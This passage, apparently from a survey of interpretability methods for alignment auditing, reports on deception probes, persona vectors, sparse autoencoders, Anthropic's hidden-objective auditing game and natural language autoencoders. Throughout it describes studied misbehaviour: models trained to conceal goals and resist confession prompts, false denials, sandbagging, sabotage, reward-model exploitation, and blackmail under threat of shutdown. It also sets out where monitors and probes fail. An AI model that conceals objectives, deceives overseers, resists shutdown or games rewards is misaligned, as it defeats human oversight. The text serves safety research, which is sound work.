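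Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the decoded map from 75% to 60%, but made the next move easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't invent a plausible plan by continuing from its own earlier guesses. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning worked better, although the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The model seems to start reasoning with a rough map and a vague route, and to finish with a decision about its next move.

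The interventions were much less informative. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed the move, but only when done at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. At the grid tokens, copying every layer is close to giving the model the other grid. The goal's location can be decoded from the activations, but nobody has found the part of the computation that uses it.

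Even a successful intervention would have tested the model's belief about where the goal square is, rather than its goal. The prompt supplied the goal, and a model instructed to avoid the square marked G would also need to represent its location. An experiment that kept the grid the same and changed the instructions would come closer to isolating the model's goal.

### Directions for character traits

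In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits of its persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One set of prompts asks the model to show a trait, such as evil, and another asks for the opposite. A second model scores the answers and discards those that are incoherent or don't show the intended character. The persona vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that show the opposite.

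The original work covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to the summary in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding a vector brought out the undesirable behaviour and subtracting the vector suppressed it. *PERSONA* (2026) used ten vectors based on the "big five" personality traits. Over a modest range, stronger steering produced stronger expression of the trait, and AI judges from three organisations agreed on this.

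Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced the vectors through the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish checkpoints from pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. This fits the view that post-training selects among characters the model learned during pretraining. The early vectors were only rough versions of the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation).

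Persona vectors can also measure a trait without changing it, though they work better for some traits than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared these measurements with how much of a trait the system prompt asked for. The amount requested explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the measurements for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination.

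The most detailed evidence that such directions matter comes from emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour of models trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in single fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

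They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest was the GPT-4o direction for morally questionable characters, which they named the "toxic persona". Steering with it could raise or lower misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results with four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

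*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the possible objection that these features only describe models that have already gone wrong. It extracts the persona directions before training any misaligned model and checks its interventions against random directions.

In two cases, the toxic persona feature revealed more than the model's behaviour did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, but the model scored 0% on their misalignment test until somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the same test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could produce it at will.

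These directions are still far from representing goals. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. An auditor who saw the toxic persona feature become more active would learn that the model was behaving more like a villain, but not what it was trying to achieve.

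Interventions may also fail in conditions their designers didn't test. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) limits how far a model's activations can drift from its usual assistant character, instead of adding a vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set with English data don't carry over to other languages.

### Deception probes and the problem of labels

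In all of this work, the researchers knew what to label, whether a box's path, a goal square or a trait, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't. The auditor can instead train a probe to recognise lying in general, then use it while the model answers questions about its goals. A single probe could then, in principle, expose any objective that the model knows about and denies.

Many of these probes follow a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The model processes simple factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. The researchers cut off the end of each statement so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

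Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind and tested them on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it rates a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The standard probe averaged 0.689 over ten sets of examples, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. On one set, where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

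Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on each of the ten sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the model's activations did contain the information. But an auditor needs labelled examples of the right kind of lie to train such a probe. Without them, the probe may learn a correlate of lying instead. Earlier probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, perhaps because they were separating factual writing from invention.

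Lies that a model is prompted to tell may also differ from lies it tells spontaneously. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on both. The detectors separated prompted lies from truthful answers with an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00, but their AUC for spontaneous lies was only 0.53 to 0.72.

The most relevant tests for hidden objectives use models that have learned to conceal something. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some fabricated citations, and others underperformed on mathematics or secretly assumed the user was a woman. All denied it when asked. Many earlier models of this kind may not have believed they were lying, so Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the model's chain of thought showed that it knew the truth.

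Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes. The Goldowsky-Dill design fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, barely above chance. A new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem was where the threshold for flagging a lie was set, since both probes still had an AUC of 0.75. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the threshold in the 2025 work. Correcting it lowered that work's headline result from at least 96% of lies caught with 1% false alarms to 73.2%.

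Larger probes do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model says something it should know to be false. Their probes read many tokens at six layers. They tested the probes on seven of the Institute's models and one of their own, asking each model about its real hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, so the probes had to tell false denials from true ones. AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. The lowest was 0.63, for the model that underperforms on mathematics, which may not have been aware that it does so. AUC for that model rose to 0.93 after an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation.

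Two things limit what an auditor can conclude from this result. The test included only false denials that the model's chain of thought revealed, so it provides little evidence about lies that don't show up there. The probe also did no better than asking the models directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This measure had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

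The probe's results on their own model depended heavily on the system prompt. They trained the model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. With the system prompt set to "enterprise", the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With the same weights and the prompt set to "free", it caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona that serves free users may not believe it has the goal. An auditor would have to use the enterprise prompt and think to ask about cloud providers for the model to tell a lie that the probe could detect.

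## Sparse features and the blind search for a planted objective

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that revealed the toxic persona feature, learns its features from a model's activations without labelled examples. Researchers then work out what each feature means. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could use SAEs and other tools to find an objective that their colleagues had planted in a model.

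### Why one neuron carries several meanings

A neuron usually stands for more than one concept, so an auditor can't just check for suspicious neurons. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, but only a few concepts matter for any one piece of text, so it can give each concept its own direction and let the directions overlap.

Suppose a model has only two numbers with which to represent cooking, law and football. It could space the three directions evenly around a circle:

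cooking = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), football = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts affect the first number and two of them affect the second, so neither number has a single meaning. We can still recover the concepts by scoring each one. We multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, add the results, and count a negative total as zero. A text about cooking has the activation (1, 0), which scores 1 for cooking and zero for the others. A text about both cooking and law has the activation (0.5, 0.87), which scores only 0.5 for each. The overlap does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

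### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE learns them with two small components. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, which is usually much longer than x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise a loss with two terms:

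L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The sparsity term, λ Σ fᵢ, penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Developers keep the directions at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

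The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) both rebuild the cooking activation perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.1 for the first description and 0.7 for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature. The penalty also pushes feature strengths below their correct values. A cooking strength of 0.95 gives a total loss of 0.0975, slightly lower than the 0.1 for the correct strength of 1. Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many features are active. TopK keeps only the k strongest, and JumpReLU sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

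Neither term of the loss measures whether the model uses the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but an auditor who finds no suspicious feature can't conclude that the model has no suspicious concept.

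### From a feature to a label

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Researchers may also check which output tokens the feature makes more likely.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, warn that labels written in one pass are often brittle. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 was labeled as expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but further tests showed that it mainly responded to informal French. Their system, InterpAgent, proposes several labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revises the labels that fail.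 If quite different labels do equally well, it reports that the feature has mixed meanings.

When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the labels, a revised label ranked above the original for 83.3% of features, compared with 79.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5% for GPT-4o mini. These results are weaker than they look, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time.

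InterpAgent can also search for features related to a given topic, such as Spanish or explosives. It compares how active each feature is on matching and non-matching prompts, and a language model then screens the candidates, keeping between 0.2% and 4% of them. This would save an auditor a lot of browsing, but only if the auditor had already guessed the right topic.

### Tracing how features influence one another

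A label describes when a feature is active, which may reveal little about what the feature does. Researchers use attribution graphs to find out. An attribution graph maps how the features active on one prompt influenced later features and the model's output. It usually relies on a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what a model's feed-forward parts compute. To build a graph, researchers:

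1. run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active;
2. hold the attention weights fixed at their values from that run, so that the features' contributions to one another simply add up;
3. multiply each feature's strength by the weight of its connection to each later feature, so that a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6;
4. remove the weakest links, then suppress some of the remaining features in the real model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

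The graph leaves out whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. It also takes attention as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why the connections between features matter. When a Claude model was asked for the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect on the answer. The second feature fed into later features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

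The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored it from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last), so guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions, it scored 0.446. When they also gave it each feature's typical downstream connections, it scored 0.355, which is better but still far from reliable.

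They also tried this on several features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Amplifying one feature made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. Only the effective feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary. Amplifying a feature shows what the model can be made to do, which may not be what it is trying to do in ordinary use.

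### Planting an objective

The 2025 audit used the model organism described earlier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that did whatever it believed reward models score highly. Anthropic chose this objective because a model could plausibly learn it from flawed training.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote blog posts, paper abstracts, company memos and webinar transcripts that discussed these errors as established facts. Many cited a fictional Oxford study. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, and it learned about the errors but didn't yet exploit them.

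Next, Anthropic trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really had those 47 errors. The researchers kept the other five out of this stage.

At this point the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore made one of the 47 errors a severe penalty for any answer that acknowledged the influence of reward models. They also used prompts designed to extract a confession during reinforcement learning, so that the model learned to resist them.

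A model trained this way might have picked up 47 separate habits instead of a general objective, so the researchers ran two tests. In one, they measured how often the model exploited the five errors it had never practised during ordinary conversations. After training on the documents alone, it did so about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the rate rose substantially during later training.

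The other test introduced new errors. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had an odd preference for code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, it put part of its answer in a pointless code block. To rule out general suggestibility, the researchers also used articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. Before the later training, it made almost no difference whose preference the article described. Afterwards, the model was more likely to follow a preference attributed to reward models than one attributed to another group.

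When the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model generalised much less, which is good evidence that its beliefs about reward models guided its behaviour. This evidence is behavioural, though, and Anthropic's definition of an objective doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally.

### Four teams search for it

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They had about a day to look for anything concerning. The plan was then to show them one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. To succeed, a team had to explain that the habit came from exploiting reward model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

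Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample contained 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which came from the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only converse with the model through an API.

| Team | Tools and data | Route to the documents | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
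| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, prefilled answers, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and text searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

One researcher was responsible for Team 1's success. The instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours, so the researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active on the final full stop. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that, among training passages, activated most strongly on the invented documents.

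This time shouldn't be read as typical for a team with SAEs. Anthropic had planned a single SAE team, but this researcher, who worked in New York, solved the problem before most of the team in California was awake. Anthropic then put the researcher and anyone who had seen the answer in Team 1 and everyone else in Team 2.

Team 2 started by chatting with the model and collecting oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, then examined features with similar directions. One of these led the team to training examples in which Anthropic had accidentally left the marker for a hidden scratchpad, a mistake that affected 44 of about 70,000. The team wrote the marker at the start of the model's answers and let the model continue, which exposed more odd behaviours. Finally, it put a list of the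 behaviours into a prompt, and the eighth most active feature led to the documents.

Team 3 had the model's weights but used only the text it generated. The team started the model's answers with a hidden scratchpad, written as the model's reminder to itself of what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team had already searched the data for two unusual names from a training example, and one also appeared in an invented document, because the language model that wrote those documents tended to reuse names. This lucky search produced the answer first, but the team was about to search for "reward model" and "Oxford study", which would also have worked.

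Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. The model's rating of itself as 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy was a strong clue, but without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that Anthropic had trained the model directly to have each quirk. The team could in principle have found the answer, because the model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 errors if someone asked about the study by name. A reader of Anthropic's announcement doubted that the team was as skilled as professional jailbreakers, so its failure doesn't prove that conversation alone can't work.

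All three winning teams succeeded by finding documents that explicitly described the reward model errors. They could then complete the list of errors by searching the data or asking the model. The SAE route also depended on those documents, since the SAEs' training data included them and the auditors interpreted each feature by reading the passages that activated it. Teams 2 and 3 also relied on the model revealing its secrets when someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

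### Comparing the techniques afterwards

Anthropic then compared eight techniques more systematically. The researchers already knew the planted objective, so they had to judge whether an auditor who didn't know it would have thought of the right query.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the training data | Worked for some terms, such as "concerning behavior", if the auditor thought of them |
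| Semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity in meaning to a query | An invented document came 20th for Team 1's sentence |
| Prefilled answers | 11% of continuations mentioned reward models or training on human feedback, and 16% described specific planted behaviours |
| Other personas | The model revealed the errors in 1.2% of conversations when it wrote the user's part, and in 11.4% of samples when it continued text about the assistant |
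| Features active on a prompt | For Team 1's sentence, the relevant feature ranked 6th of a million on the word "behaviors" |
| Features that cause a behaviour when steered | Found the relevant features, but only with large interventions |
| Features active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Two of the 83 features active there in more than 90% of chats concerned reward model errors |
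| Random noise added to activations | The model revealed its secrets less than 1% of the time |

Semantic search was the most awkward result for interpretability. Searching with the same sentence Team 1 had used, a small, separate model with no access to the audited model also found the documents. Team 1's success had astonished Anthropic, which took it as a sign that SAEs could extract knowledge a model was hiding. But Team 1's feature may just have responded to text about misbehaving AI, which both the sentence and the documents contained.

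SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the odd behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, a semantic search using the recipe finds only other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward model errors. An auditor looking for a hidden reason needs this kind of link between the behaviour and knowledge on a quite different subject.

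The steering results support a causal link between features for reward model errors and the planted behaviours. Steering with these features often had large effects, but sometimes in the wrong direction, so that amplifying a feature made the behaviour less likely. The researchers couldn't explain this. They had to rank features by the size of the effect and ignore its sign, and they were unsure whether the same settings would work on another model.

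### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids these limits by using AI agents, which can start afresh for each attempt. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and a further process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

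Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the agents' successes, so SAEs evidently helped. But semantic search again required access to the incriminating documents. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model. Anthropic has since had agents audit the same model with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Benchmarks such as AuditBench and Pando test auditing tools on many more models.

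An auditor also has to avoid false positives. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* with five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of the other two. Unlike the model in the 2025 game, however, the saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal their goals.

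### DeepMind's negative results and the replies

In the same month that Anthropic published the auditing game, a team at Google DeepMind said it was scaling back its research on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already outperform simpler methods on some useful task. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

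The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. It also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous sentence in capitals. The team expected an SAE to have an advantage here, because a classifier that used just a few meaningful features should have been less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well, while those that used about 20 could but were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

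SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Even this may not require an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could spot accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly seeing promising SAE results disappear once they found a strong method to compare against.

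Marks, who co-led the auditing game, objected that DeepMind's task didn't test what SAEs are for. Even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better classifiers, because there is no strong reason for a classifier based on a few concepts to generalise better. Another reader pointed out that the SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the labels. A fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

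Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision didn't rest on this one experiment. He said SAEs had also disappointed on other tasks, and had succeeded mostly in contrived settings or in discovery. If they were as good as people had hoped, he argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them.

Both sides regard SAEs as a way to generate hypotheses, and Smith and colleagues name the auditing game as a promising use. Marks accepts that the success of semantic search should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. But Marks thinks most of its value lies in cases where researchers can't collect data that separates two motives, such as telling people what the model thinks is true and telling them what they already believe. A linear probe needs such data. One reader doubted that these cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data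 as into interpretability.

In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), the DeepMind team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs rebuilt activations, since nobody knew what a given level of accuracy meant in practice. The team had learned far more from trying SAEs on concrete tasks. For auditing, the results make it fairly clear that a linear probe works better for recognising something the auditor already has examples of, while an SAE may help when the auditor has no examples and needs an idea of what to look for.

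### What a planted objective can show

The auditing game shows that, under favourable conditions, people can find a hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it is. It doesn't show how often they would find one that arose in ordinary training, because planting an objective makes it easier to find in some ways and harder in others.

The auditors' main advantage was that the training data described the errors in plain language. An objective that emerges from millions of scored answers may not appear in any document. The model might then struggle to describe its objective, and SAE features for it might be harder to learn and label. A reader of Anthropic's announcement observed that this is a particular concern with reinforcement learning, and one of the researchers replied that the documents had plausibly helped every technique they tried. Even with an empty prompt, the model revealed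 the errors in 2.4% of its outputs. The researcher expected that this rate would have been about zero if the documents had been mixed into pretraining.

Planting an objective can also leave traces unrelated to the objective's role in behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of random web text, and averaged the differences over 10,000 texts. Although the web text was unrelated to the training, adding the average difference to the model's activations made it write in the style of its training material. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model began a text on baking methods.

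An AI agent that saw this evidence identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. The traces mostly disappeared when the training mixed in unrelated text, but the models then sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting an after-effect of the training method that a more broadly trained model wouldn't have.

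Other features of the game made the auditors' task harder. Anthropic had trained the model to resist the attacks that auditors would try, and a model with an accidental objective might not have had such training. Real developers would also know far more about their training process than the teams did, and could compare the model with earlier versions.

Early evidence on behaviours that nobody planted is discouraging for tools that read activations. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviours in models and tests how changes to the prompt affect them. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the test results no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Because the behaviours were not concealed objectives, the transcript may have contained most of what the agents needed.

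## Translating activations into sentences

An SAE feature is only a number until someone labels it. Other tools skip this step and turn an activation directly into words, which may be a ranked list of tokens, an answer to a question or a few paragraphs of text. These tools are much easier to use, but it is harder to know whether the words are true.

### From single words to answers

The oldest of these tools is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the transformer's final step, which turns the last activation into token scores, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The highest-scoring tokens show roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. This works only if the earlier layer represents things the same way as the last one, which is a reasonable assumption near the end of a model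 but a poor one near the beginning.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles to take activations as part of a prompt. The researcher writes a question with a placeholder token in it, and the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that token:

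h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector is always as long as the one it joins.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the other model's system prompt, such as what tone the prompt required. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

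Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never wrote it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so what they learned must apply beyond their training tasks.

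Like probes, oracles depend on labels, which researchers can write only for things they already know, such as the contents of a system prompt. An oracle that answers a question about a model's hidden aims is therefore extrapolating. Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles were often wrong, and gave an answer even when they had little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Further training can also make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts.

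### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that doesn't need labelled answers. The method trains two language models together, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Both start as copies of the model under study, which doesn't change. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, called an explanation. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation must have carried much of the information in the activation.

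Training begins with a warm start on summaries (steps 1 to 3) and continues with reinforcement learning (steps 4 and 5):

1. The researchers cut snippets of text at random points and save the studied model's activation at the last token of each.
2. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features of each snippet that a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next.
3. They fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
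4. The verbalizer writes explanations for new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each. The smaller the error, the higher the verbalizer's reward. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start.
5. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, with the original activations as the correct answers.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the reward for an explanation is −‖h − ĥ‖², and the reconstruction loss is the average error:

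L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

This formula doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. Without the warm start, the verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, and in some early runs its text ended up garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from guessing the average activation h̄ every time:

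FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it for either one gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor reconstructs the first activation as (0.7, 0.5), the squared error is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. If it does equally well on the second, FVE is 1 − 0.34/0.5 = 0.32. With better explanations, it might reconstruct the first as (0.9, 0.4), which has an error of 0.17. The same error on the second would give an FVE of 0.66.

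Real NLAs improved by about this much, with FVE typically rising from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took much longer than the last. The explanations also became more informative on tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

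An NLA needs no question, which is useful when an auditor doesn't know what to ask. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. But an NLA generates around 500 tokens for every activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

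### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it complete the couplet. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

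They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. Only about half the attempts worked, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

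This edit may simply have made the model more likely to write the word "mouse". The second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference at a single token of the system prompt produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

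The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the result is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used to decide, in this case a belief about which numbers earn a reward. The change in behaviour suggests that the model was also trying to get the reward, but it may just have read the formula as an instruction. The effect was also fragile. How often the model chose even numbers depended heavily on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

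### Finding a planted objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried NLAs on the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. That model exploits supposed errors in reward models. The auditors were AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, an agent had to show that the model was aware that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

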